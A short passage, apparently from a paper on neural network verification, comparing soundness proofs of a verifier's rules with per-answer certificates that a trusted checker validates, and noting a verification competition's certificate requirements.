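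A soundness proof would cover inputs and networks that no competition includes, but only for the part of the verifier it describes. For example, ProveSound could prove that Vibecheck's ReLU rule is sound, but not that Vibecheck's branch-and-bound code visits every case. Certificates would cover both the rule and the branch-and-bound code for each answer whose certificate passes the check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, and it would matter much less whether a person or a language model wrote the verifier. The competition already requires a counterexample for every violation, and Ladner and colleagues list mandatory certificates for proved properties as one of its long-term goals.
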